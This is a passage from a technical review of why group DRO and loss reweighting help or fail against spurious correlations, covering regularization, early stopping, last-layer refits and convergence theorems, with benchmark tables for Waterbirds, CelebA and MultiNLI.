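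Not all of the more recent results favor the refit. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected biased networks more strongly than the balanced refit did. But group DRO used the entire training set, while the refit used a small subset with the same number of minority examples. Because the group DRO networks were not also refit, the comparison ranks two complete methods but does not isolate the effect of the representation.

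## Early stopping and weight decay in group DRO training

The group DRO results so far come from networks trained with early stopping. Without early stopping or some other strong regularization, group DRO often does little better than ERM, which was the central finding of Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper. Early stopping and weight decay affect every layer, so they might help by protecting the representation, in which case group DRO's success would depend partly on better features. Refits of networks trained with and without these settings suggest that most of the benefit is in the last layer, with some exceptions.

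### Group DRO with standard and strong regularization

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, which pulls every parameter toward zero at each training step. Sagawa and colleagues first trained their image networks with the usual λ = 0.0001 and their BERT network with no weight decay. They trained until the networks fitted the training data, for 300 epochs (passes through the training set) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.

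They then tested stronger weight decay and early stopping separately. For weight decay, they set λ to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they kept the standard settings but trained for only one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the training and test sets.

| Dataset | Regularization | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
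|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
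| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard regularization, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as ERM on CelebA and was 0.7 points better on MultiNLI. It was 16.9 points better on Waterbirds, but this difference may not be reliable. When Izmailov and colleagues trained group DRO on Waterbirds without early stopping, its worst-group accuracy averaged 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points, compared with 68.9% for ERM.

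Regularization alone does not protect the minority groups. On Waterbirds, strong weight decay lowered ERM's test accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 21.3%, and stopping after one epoch lowered it to 6.7%. When a network cannot fit every example, getting the smallest groups wrong adds least to the average loss that ERM minimizes. Group DRO penalizes those errors heavily because it minimizes the loss on the worst group. The large gains therefore come from combining the robust objective with a limit on how closely the network fits its training data.

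Sagawa and colleagues tried seven weight decay values from 0.01 to 10 with BERT on MultiNLI and found worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than with no weight decay.

### Why a perfect fit leaves group DRO little to act on

The ERM objective is the sum Σₖ (nₖ / n) Lₖ, and no loss is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Rearranging this for group k gives

Lₖ ≤ (n / nₖ) × average loss

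For waterbirds on land, n / nₖ is 4,795 / 56, or about 86. If a network's average training loss is 0.0001, its loss on this group is at most 0.009. A network with near-minimal average loss therefore also has near-minimal worst-group loss, so no other network can do much better on the group DRO objective.

The training steps also have less effect as the losses shrink. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a two-class logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. At p = 0.999, an example's gradient is 1/500 of its size at p = 0.5, and it remains small even when multiplied by a larger group weight.

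The group weights almost stop changing. If the minority's loss were 0.001 higher than the majority's and the step size ν were 0.01, the minority's weight relative to the majority's would grow by only about 12% over the roughly 11,000 steps in 300 epochs of Waterbirds training. The losses never reach zero, so the weights could still matter over much longer training, a possibility that convergence proofs address.

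Once every group has a training loss near zero, differences in test accuracy come from how well the model generalizes to new examples. Group DRO does not measure this because its objective includes only training losses. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that regularization helps by narrowing the difference between training and test performance, so that a low worst-group training loss also produces a low worst-group test loss.

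### Adjusting for group size

Even with strong weight decay, the generalization gap was much larger for small groups than for large ones. In the Waterbirds group DRO network, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The C/√nₖ adjustment is meant to address this difference.

Sagawa and colleagues got their best validation result on Waterbirds with C = 2. At that value, the adjusted losses for waterbirds on land and landbirds on land are equal when the first group's training loss is 0.23 lower. They found that C = 4 overcompensated, improving performance on the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

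Combined with strong weight decay, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The adjustment cannot replace regularization. If all training losses are near zero, the constants alone determine which group has the highest adjusted loss, and that is always the smallest group. Group DRO then concentrates on a group the network already fits almost perfectly.

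In their final benchmark, Sagawa and colleagues searched over weight decay and the number of epochs for every method, and over C for group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | Group reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

The 10-to-40-point improvement over ERM comes from these results. Group reweighting came close to group DRO on Waterbirds but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, where it appeared to fit the rarest group better and the others less well.

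### Where long training does its damage

Sagawa and colleagues measured complete networks, so their results cannot separate damage to the representation from damage to the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues separate the two by refitting the last layer of group DRO networks at both the early-stopped and last checkpoints. The table gives worst-group accuracy at the last checkpoint and, in parentheses, its difference in points from early-stopped group DRO.

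| Dataset | Base, last checkpoint | Refit, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.5 (−22.2) | 88.2 (−1.7) |
| CelebA | 66.3 (−24.3) | 90.4 (−0.7) |
| FMOW | 30.2 (−2.9) | 40.3 (−2.2) |
| MultiNLI | 70.1 (−3.4) | 71.8 (−1.5) |
| CivilComments | 70.6 (−9.8) | 80.2 (+2.9) |
| Average | 61.1 (−12.5) | 74.2 (−0.6) |

Training to the end lowers group DRO's performance by an average of 12.5 points before the last layer is refit and 0.6 points after. On Waterbirds and CelebA, where the initial drop exceeds 20 points, refitting recovers nearly all of it. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that late in training a network may put more weight on the spurious feature while its representation keeps the information about the core feature. They also found that refitting removed the need for early stopping across a range of group DRO runs.

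FMOW and MultiNLI fit this explanation less well. Long training did little damage on either dataset, but the refit left about three quarters of that damage on FMOW and almost half on MultiNLI. These results come from single runs, and differences of about two points are hard to distinguish from noise.

Tracking refit WGA during training leads to a similar conclusion. Under ERM, refit WGA came close to its best value within five epochs on every dataset and then stayed roughly constant, even where base WGA declined. Under group DRO, it was less stable on Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds it declined as training continued, though by less than base WGA. Long group DRO training therefore seems to harm the Waterbirds representation slightly, unlike long ERM training.

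#### Group reweighting on CelebA

The clearest exception is group reweighting on CelebA, where refit WGA was 85.4% at the last checkpoint and 89.8% with early stopping. With three runs each, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 8 points. However, this is the largest improvement among eleven comparisons of early-stopped and last checkpoints, so chance may have inflated it.

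Across those eleven comparisons, which cover group DRO and the two reweighting methods, early stopping raised refit WGA in six cases and lowered it in five. The direction seems to depend on the dataset. For all three methods, early stopping improved the representation on CelebA by 0.7 to 4.4 points and worsened it on CivilComments by 1.6 to 2.9 points.

Memorization could explain the CelebA result. Group reweighting draws a quarter of its examples from the 1,387 photographs of blond men. If an epoch has as many draws as the dataset has images, each of these photographs appears about 29 times per epoch and almost 600 times in 20 epochs. The network could learn to recognize individual photographs by details that are useless for new ones, and the earlier layers would have to encode those details. But repetition alone is not enough to damage the representation, because on Waterbirds the same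 calculation gives over 2,000 appearances for each waterbird on land, and refit WGA was still 91.3% at the last checkpoint.

*FairDropout* (2025) provides separate evidence that memorization can occur in the earlier layers. The method ties some neurons to particular training examples and switches them off at test time. In a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, these neurons were after the third of the network's main blocks, well before the last layer. With the same last layer, worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45% with these neurons on and about 80% with them off. This shows that the problem can be corrected without changing the last layer. It is consistent with the refit results, since a new last layer might reduce the influence of the same memorized details.

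#### Neural collapse

Long training could also harm a representation through neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class converge to their average. Most examples in a class come from the majority, so the majority would dominate that average. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested whether neural collapse explains the success of refits. Collapse did not seem to occur within the usual number of ERM epochs on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments or MultiNLI. It is therefore an unlikely cause of ERM's poor base WGA, but these results do not show whether it occurs under group DRO.

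### Weight decay and the representation

Izmailov and colleagues trained ERM networks on each image dataset with seven weight decay values λ from 0 to 0.01. On CelebA, the network with no weight decay had the lowest base WGA, about 5 points below the best, but the highest WGA after a refit. A setting with poor base WGA can therefore produce the best representation.

Zero weight decay also gave competitive refit results on the other datasets. Some weight decay appeared to improve the representation on only one image dataset, FMOW. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that stronger decay mainly makes the last layer rely less on the spurious feature.

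Regularization can have this effect even when there is no representation to learn. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyzes ERM on inputs with a core part and a spurious part, and derives how the solution's reliance on the spurious part depends on the regularization strength and the features' covariance. In linear regression the features are fixed, so regularization can only change their weights.

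On MultiNLI, much stronger weight decay clearly damaged the representation. Izmailov and colleagues tested larger values because they trained BERT with a different optimizer, AdamW. The last column shows how well a second linear classifier predicts the negation words from the same representation.

| Weight decay | Base WGA | Refit WGA | WGA for predicting the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 83.6 |
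| 1 | 63.2 | 74.6 | 90.1 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 66.0 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 39.9 | 66.0 |

Raising the decay from 0 to 1 lowered base WGA by 2.9 points and slightly raised refit WGA, which suggests that the last layer changed. At a decay of 3, refit WGA was 7.8 points lower than with no decay, while the spurious feature was easier to decode than before. Strong decay had removed some of the core feature but left the simpler, spurious one intact. At a decay of 10, both features were harder to decode.

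Weight decay and early stopping mostly affect the last layer when the network is pretrained and the settings are moderate. This supports the weighting explanation of group DRO's success, because group DRO often needs regularization to find a good last layer, but learning a good representation usually doesn't require it.

#### Weight decay depends on the learning rate

The image experiments do not fully establish the effect of the strong weight decay that Sagawa and colleagues used. Their values were 0.1 and 1.0, ten and a hundred times the highest value in the ERM sweep. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, because higher rates made training unstable. On Waterbirds, they lowered it from 0.001 to 0.00001. At each step, weight decay shrinks the parameters by an amount proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient λ, so the same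 λ can have quite different effects in experiments with different learning rates.

*Rank2Replace* (2026), which proposes another method for shifted test data, varied learning rate and weight decay separately for its group DRO baseline. At a learning rate of 0.0001, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2%. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same change reduced it from 58.3% to 49.3%. Advice to use strong weight decay with group DRO is therefore unreliable unless it specifies the learning rate.

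Without weight decay, changing the learning rate by a factor of 100 shifted worst-group accuracy by 4.9 points for group DRO and 2.0 points for the balanced refit. The smaller shift for the refit is consistent with the learning rate mainly affecting the last layer, although the two methods also train the rest of the network differently.

Designers of new robust objectives still treat regularization and timing as part of the method. *STaR-DRO* (2026) recommends a weight decay of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 for its own variant, often higher when there are many groups or very small ones. It also recommends waiting until the second epoch or later to start the robust reweighting. Before then, a group may have a high loss simply because the representation is still poorly developed, so the reweighting could concentrate on the wrong groups.

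### How core and spurious features change during training

If a network learned the core feature only late in training, early stopping could leave that feature out of the representation. Pretrained networks largely avoid this risk, as the rapid rise in their refit WGA shows. Experiments on artificial data show what can happen when a network must learn both features from scratch.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the label was the product of ten entries and the spurious feature was the product of four others, which is easier to learn. The spurious feature matched the label in 90% of examples. At successive points in training, the researchers refitted the last layer on balanced data to measure how well each feature could be decoded.

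The network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. With unlimited new data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at a 99% correlation. With limited data, slower learning also led to worse final performance. The spurious feature remained decodable after the network had learned the core one.

The core and spurious features ended up in largely separate sets of neurons. Qiu and colleagues found that a balanced refit worked mainly by reducing the last-layer weights on the spurious set. This separation helps explain why a new last layer can undo so much of the damage from long training. The neurons for the core feature are still there, and the refit only has to reweight the two sets.

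*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) reproduces part of this pattern in theory and identifies a case in which it fails. The paper analyzes a two-layer network trained on data whose label depends on whether two input coordinates are equal. A third coordinate matches the label except in a minority share r of the examples.

In the first of two main phases of training, the network learns the spurious coordinate exponentially fast, because that coordinate alone gives a strong signal from the start, while the core feature needs two coordinates together. In the second, the network classifies the majority examples with growing confidence, so their gradients shrink. Since these examples make up nearly all of the data, the core feature almost stops growing.

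LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that minority accuracy approaches zero if r shrinks fast enough as the number of input coordinates grows. This happens even after enough training to learn the core feature in the absence of the spurious one. The failure would then be in the representation, which would contain almost no core feature for a refit to use.

When r stays constant, their simulations show the core feature emerging later, in separate neurons, while the spurious feature remains. For a simplified model of one neuron, they derived when the core feature overtakes the spurious one:

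crossing time = ln(√γ / s₀) / (2r(1 − r)γ), where γ = ln((1 − r)/r)

Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and s₀ is the initial strength of the core feature. At r = 5%, γ is 2.94, the same as the spurious feature's evidence in the earlier two-feature example. With s₀ = 0.01, the crossing time is about 18 at r = 5% and 59 at r = 1%. Stopping between those times would leave the core feature dominant in the r = 5% network but still weak in the r = 1% network.

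The formula also suggests how a robust objective could improve the representation. When training always uses new data, giving the minority 20% of the loss has the same average effect as making it 20% of the data. Raising the minority's share of the loss from 1% to 20% would cut the crossing time from 59 to about 11. Group DRO might therefore learn the core feature sooner when training is short, the minority is tiny and the network starts from scratch. LaBonte and Muthukumar did not train group DRO, so this is a prediction from a simplified model.

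*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a network that is almost linear in its parameters, the spurious feature develops faster early in training if it is frequent and strong enough.

Other training choices can change the representation more directly. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared two optimizers, Adam and plain gradient descent on small batches (SGD), on artificial data similar to that of Qiu and colleagues. After the last layer was refit, the core feature was significantly easier to decode from the Adam network than from the SGD network, and the spurious feature was harder. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that the learning rate also affects robustness. A comparison of ERM with group DRO should therefore use the same optimizer and learning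 rate for both, or an effect of those settings could be mistaken for an effect of the objective.

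## Why reweighting the loss has little lasting effect

Once a network fits its training data, little loss remains for group DRO to reweight. Theorists have proved for several kinds of model that even with much longer training, group DRO and ERM lead to the same final model. This helps explain why group DRO without regularization often performs no better than ERM.

The proofs do not explain why regularized group DRO networks beat ERM before a balanced refit but only tie with it afterwards. The existing explanations are partly conjecture.

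### Loss weights fade as training continues

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight, usually so that rare classes or groups count for more. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs without regularization, the effect had disappeared for most ratios.

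Networks trained with different class weights also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, while runs that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting, which slightly raises the first figure. Even so, changing the class weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the seed.

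In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples from one class had a lasting effect. The network assigned more test images to the larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this.

The effect of the loss weights can take a long time to fade. When BERT was trained to recognize paraphrases, it needed over 100 epochs to settle under the most extreme weightings, although practitioners usually train it for three or four. An ℓ2 penalty, which acts much like weight decay, preserved part of the loss weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found the same for both methods, except that the ℓ2 penalty helped only when the training data were balanced.

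A residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, still showed some effect of the weights after 1,000 epochs. The effect vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalization. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalization, so the effect of the weights may not fade completely in Waterbirds and CelebA experiments.

### Group DRO as generalized reweighting

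Byrd and Lipton kept their weights fixed, whereas group DRO changes them at every step. Zhai and colleagues cover both cases with a class of algorithms that they call generalized reweighting. At each step t, such an algorithm gives every training example i a weight wᵢ(t), with the weights summing to 1, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss

Σᵢ wᵢ(t) ℓᵢ(θ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The rule for choosing the weights can be anything, including one that depends on the current losses.

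| Algorithm | Weight of an example in group k |
|---|---|
| ERM | 1/n |
| Importance weighting over K groups | 1/(K nₖ) |
| Group DRO | qₖ(t)/nₖ |

Group DRO still belongs to this class when the adjustment C/√nₖ is added. The adjustment is a constant, so its gradient is zero and it affects training only through the group weights qₖ.

### Why the weights cannot change where a linear model ends

Consider a linear model, which predicts θ · x for an input x, with the squared loss ½(θ · x − y)². The gradient of one example's loss is the prediction error multiplied by the input, so each training step is

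θ ← θ − η Σᵢ wᵢ(t) (θ · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. The weights determine how much of each input the step adds or subtracts. Whatever they are, the step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, and so is the total change in θ since the start.

Now suppose the training inputs are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a linear combination of the others. This requires at least as many parameters as examples. Fitting n labels then means solving n independent equations in n coefficients, so exactly one linear combination of the inputs fits every label. If the training loss goes to zero, θ must converge to that combination.

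Zhai and colleagues also proved that the loss goes to zero if each weight settles at a positive value and the learning rate is small enough. The final parameters depend on the training examples and the starting parameters, but not on the weights.

#### An example with three parameters

Let the training data be x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with label −1, and start from θ = (0, 0, 0). Both predictions are then 0, so the errors are −1 and 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first step moves θ in the direction

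0.9 x₁ − 0.1 x₂ = (0.9, −0.1, 0.8)

With equal weights, the direction is (0.5, −0.5, 0). The two models start out quite differently.

Every later θ has the form a x₁ + b x₂ = (a, b, a + b). To fit the labels, it must satisfy 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1. The only solution is a = 1 and b = −1, so both models end at θ = (1, −1, 0).

The table gives the predictions for the two inputs with a learning rate of 0.01.

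| Training steps | Equal weights, x₁ | Equal weights, x₂ | Weights 0.9 and 0.1, x₁ | Weights 0.9 and 0.1, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.98 | −0.65 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

After 200 steps, the model with unequal weights has almost fitted x₁, while its prediction for x₂ still has the wrong sign. Stopping then would preserve the effect of the weights, which is gone after 5,000 steps.

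Other parameters also fit both labels, such as (0, −2, 1), but they are not combinations of x₁ and x₂, so training from zero cannot reach them. A different starting point can lead to a different solution. From (0, 0, 1), for example, training ends at (2/3, −4/3, 1/3) under both weightings.

#### A test on six images

Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1, with a linear model of 784 parameters. They trained it with ERM, importance weighting and group DRO. All three training losses went to zero, and the three parameter vectors converged to the same point. Group DRO's weights also converged, as the proof requires.

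This theorem does not cover the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, even if the rest of the network stays fixed. The last layer's inputs are 4,795 representations with 2,048 coordinates each, so they cannot all be linearly independent. A result for classification requires only a weaker condition.

### Why the weights fade under the usual classification loss

Classifiers usually minimize the logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy, rather than the squared loss. For a label y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is y times the logit. The loss keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier separates the classes, training keeps making its parameters larger, but its predictions depend only on their direction.

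For large margins, the loss is close to e⁻ᵐ. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w)

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the margin. For w = 256, that is about 5.5. A shift of this size matters a great deal when margins are around 5 and very little when they are around 500.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that the effect of reweighting on a linear classifier vanishes in the limit of long training. If the classes are separable and the weights are fixed and positive, the direction of θ converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and duplicates do not change which examples are nearest.

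This result holds only if the data are separable. In the two-feature example, the classes overlap because the core feature is normally distributed, so no last layer fits every example. Improving the fit on one group worsens it on another, and the loss weights permanently affect the balance between them, which is why group DRO and ERM ended with different last layers.

Zhai and colleagues extended the result for separable data to weights that change during training, as long as each weight converges to a positive value. Their proof again requires linearly independent inputs, which the last layer of a Waterbirds network does not have. For that layer, the result for separable data applies to fixed weights whenever the representation separates the classes, but the extension does not apply to group DRO's changing weights.

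#### How long the limit takes to arrive

Xu and colleagues' bound on the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million. The choice of loss weights affects the size of the bound but not this rate.

Practical training seems to stop well short of the limit. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* measured the distance from the maximum-margin direction while retraining last layers without regularization. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the last layer had still not converged after ten times the usual number of steps. A network that fits all its training data may therefore still be far from the limit it is heading toward.

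#### Losses that preserve the weights

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure of weighting to the exponential tail of the loss rather than to the network's ability to fit every example. They replaced this tail with one that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/mᵅ. Multiplying that loss by a weight w is equivalent to dividing the margin by w^(1/α), and the effect does not become negligible as margins grow because it is proportional to the margin. For linear classifiers on separable data, they proved that the direction the classifier converges to depends on the weights.

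They also tested the idea on ResNet-50 with 2% of the CelebA training set, a subset whose smallest group has 33 images. All the networks in the table fitted every training example, without early stopping or strong regularization. The figures are averages over ten seeds.

| Loss and weighting | Worst-group accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 43.1 | 2.9 |
| Cross-entropy, fixed group weights | 43.1 | 2.9 |
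| Cross-entropy, group DRO | 60.4 | 2.4 |
| Polynomial tail, fixed group weights | 53.3 | 1.5 |
| Polynomial tail, group DRO | 66.5 | 1.9 |
| Cross-entropy, groups cut to equal size | 72.1 | 8.6 |

Replacing cross-entropy with a polynomial-tailed loss raised worst-group accuracy by 10.2 points with fixed weights and 6.1 points with group DRO. In the fixed-weight comparison, Wang and colleagues also raised the weights to the power of 2.5 for the polynomial loss. Stronger weights alone do not seem to explain the gain, because squaring the weights under cross-entropy in a related experiment slightly lowered average accuracy on a balanced test set.

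In Wang and colleagues' experiments, group DRO with ordinary cross-entropy beat ERM by 17.3 points, even though both fitted every training example. The convergence theorems might lead one to expect a tie, and Sagawa and colleagues found one on the full CelebA dataset with standard regularization. Wang and colleagues' networks may have differed because they were still far from the limit the theorems describe. Wang and colleagues did not refit the last layers, so their results don't show which part of the network produced the gain.

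Early stopping made the loss's tail matter less. With fixed group weights, it raised average accuracy on the balanced CelebA test set from 79.3% to 84.9% for cross-entropy and from 80.7% to 84.0% for the polynomial loss. Someone who already stops training early would therefore gain little on this dataset by changing the loss.

### From linear models to wide networks

A deep network's output is not linear in its parameters, but the output of a very wide network comes close during training. With so many parameters, each one has to move only slightly for the network to fit its data. Its output then stays near

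f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the starting parameters and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. This is a linear model whose input is the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) instead of x, so the argument about combinations of inputs applies again.

Zhai and colleagues proved that a wide fully connected network trained with the squared loss ends with nearly the same predictions under ERM as under any generalized reweighting whose weights converge to positive values. The predictions at any test input differ by at most a constant times d^(−1/4), where d is the width of the layers, so making the network 16 times as wide halves the bound. The proof assumes that both networks start from the same parameters and that the activation function is differentiable everywhere, which excludes ReLU, the activation function in ResNet-50.

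For classification there is no equivalent theorem without regularization. The parameters grow without limit under the logistic loss, and the linear approximation breaks down.

#### How strong the regularization has to be

Zhai and colleagues then added a penalty on the squared distance between the parameters and their starting values. If the squared loss on the training data still falls below a small number ε, the penalized network's predictions differ from unpenalized ERM's by at most about a constant times √ε. Regularization can therefore make a substantial difference only if it keeps the network from fitting its training data closely.

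The six-image experiment gave the same result. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO still converged to the same parameters with a penalty strength of 0.1, but with a strength of 10 their training losses stayed above zero and they ended with different parameters.

The result for the logistic loss is weaker. It guarantees that the penalized network makes the same predictions as a particular maximum-margin classifier, but only on inputs where that classifier's output exceeds a threshold. The threshold is proportional to 1/√(−ln 2ε), so cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it by only about a third.

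These theorems are consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, in which the settings that made group DRO work also lowered its training accuracy on the worst group. But because the theorems only describe when regularization has too little effect, they cannot establish that stronger regularization will help the minority. Stronger regularization might equally make the network worse for every group.

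### What the theorems leave out

In a network wide enough for these proofs, training hardly changes the representation. Researchers call this regime lazy training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results from it may not carry over to ordinary networks. The networks in the benchmark comparison were not all in this regime. ERM training on MultiNLI greatly raised BERT's refit WGA, so BERT's representation must have changed considerably.

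The theorems also imply that group DRO and ERM end with the same predictions, and therefore the same worst-group accuracy, but group DRO had a large lead in the benchmarks before the refit. The theorems describe the unregularized runs in which group DRO loses its advantage, but they don't explain why a successful run differs from ERM mostly in its last layer.

Xu and colleagues' result for nonlinear networks does not assume the lazy regime. As the strength of a penalty on parameter size shrinks toward zero, the smallest margin on the training data, measured after scaling the parameters to unit length, approaches its largest possible value whatever the loss weights are. But two networks can have the same smallest margin and different representations, so this result does not settle the question either.

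#### A model with trainable representations

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyzes a model in which the representation is free to change. The model leaves out the network's inputs and earlier layers, and treats each training example's representation as a set of parameters to train together with the last layer. It uses the squared loss, and the data have some large classes and some small ones.

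If each large class has R times as many examples as each small one, ERM takes about √R times as long to learn to tell small classes apart as to tell large classes apart. Weights proportional to 1/√(class size) make the model learn all of these distinctions at about the same speed. With or without these weights, the model converges to the same final predictions on the training examples.

A small network showed the same pattern on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Under ERM, it told the large classes apart by step 40 but the small ones only by step 183. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70.

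In this model, reweighting can change the representation early in training, much as it can in LaBonte and Muthukumar's crossing-time formula. If anything, this makes the near-tie in refit worst-group accuracy more surprising, because the successful group DRO runs stopped early. The model covers rare classes rather than spurious features, and because it leaves out the inputs, it cannot predict how well the representation works on new examples.

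### Why ERM learns the core feature at all

If ERM already learns the core feature well, group DRO can improve the representation only slightly, and most of its gain must come from the last layer. Part of the explanation therefore depends on why ERM would learn a feature needed to classify the minority group when its objective gives that group little weight.

#### The core feature also helps on the majority

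A network that uses only the background of a Waterbirds image cannot be certain of the label, and the bird provides further evidence. In the two-feature example, the best last layer that ignores the core feature has an average loss of 0.20 under ERM, and using both features lowers it to 0.12. The loss decreases for both the majority and the minority, but the majority accounts for only about a seventh of the reduction.

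Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, proved a stronger version for a two-layer linear network that predicts a number. In their model, every training example follows the spurious correlation, so there is no minority at all. They distinguish core noise, the part of the label that the core feature cannot explain, from spurious noise, the random variation in the spurious feature for a given label. If their standard deviations are σ_core and σ_spu, the predictor with the lowest training loss gives the core feature this share of the weight:

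share of the core feature = σ_spu² / (σ_core² + σ_spu²)

The share is above zero whenever the spurious feature is noisy, since combining two noisy sources gives a better prediction than using either one.

When the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, Ye and colleagues also bound the loss after fitting a new last layer to data without the correlation. With enough training, this loss is at most 1 + σ_core²/σ_spu² times the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. If the core noise is half as large as the spurious noise, the core feature gets 80% of the weight and the bound is 1.25 times the minimum. A robust objective that improved the representation could then reduce the loss after refitting by at most a factor of 1.25.

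Of these results, this bound comes closest to explaining the tie, but it applies only to the linear model and only while the core feature is less noisy than the spurious feature. For nonlinear networks, the conclusions depend on the assumptions made about the data. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves for a simplified network that ERM learns core and spurious features at the same time, and that the stronger signal dominates throughout. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyzes a two-layer convolutional network and concludes that ERM fails to learn the core feature.

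ERM can learn the core feature even when the trained classifier does not use it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Dominoes, a dataset whose images each join a simple picture (the spurious feature) to a more complex one (the core feature). Some networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, yet a linear classifier could still decode the core feature from their representations.

#### Pretraining may already supply the core feature

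Pretraining can affect the result under the convergence proofs, because the final parameters depend on the starting parameters but not on the loss weights. Zhai and colleagues therefore suggest a better starting point or more training data as ways to improve robustness.

Refits of the pretrained networks suggest that this explanation works best for Waterbirds and worst for MultiNLI. Pretraining may still have made the core feature in MultiNLI easy to learn with either objective, but the refits do not test this.

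#### The network can memorize a small minority

Group DRO can raise the weight of a few minority images, but it cannot add new ones. If the network memorizes those few images, the extra weight does not help it learn the core feature, which would explain why a large change in the loss weights can leave worst-group accuracy after refitting unchanged.

The CelebA experiment with 33 minority images supports part of this account. With fixed group weights, the networks fitted all 33 images but classified only 43.1% of the worst test group correctly, the same as without weights. Networks trained on equal-sized groups of at most 33 images each averaged 72.1%. The large standard error makes the size of this gain uncertain, but the result suggests that the minority images contained enough information for much better performance, and that their small number alone does not force a network to merely memorize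 them.

Memorization is a less convincing explanation for the results on CelebA and CivilComments, where the smallest groups have more than a thousand training examples and group DRO still improved refit WGA little or not at all over ERM. The successful group DRO runs also stopped before fitting every minority example, which left less opportunity for memorization.

#### The last layer may be the easiest part to change

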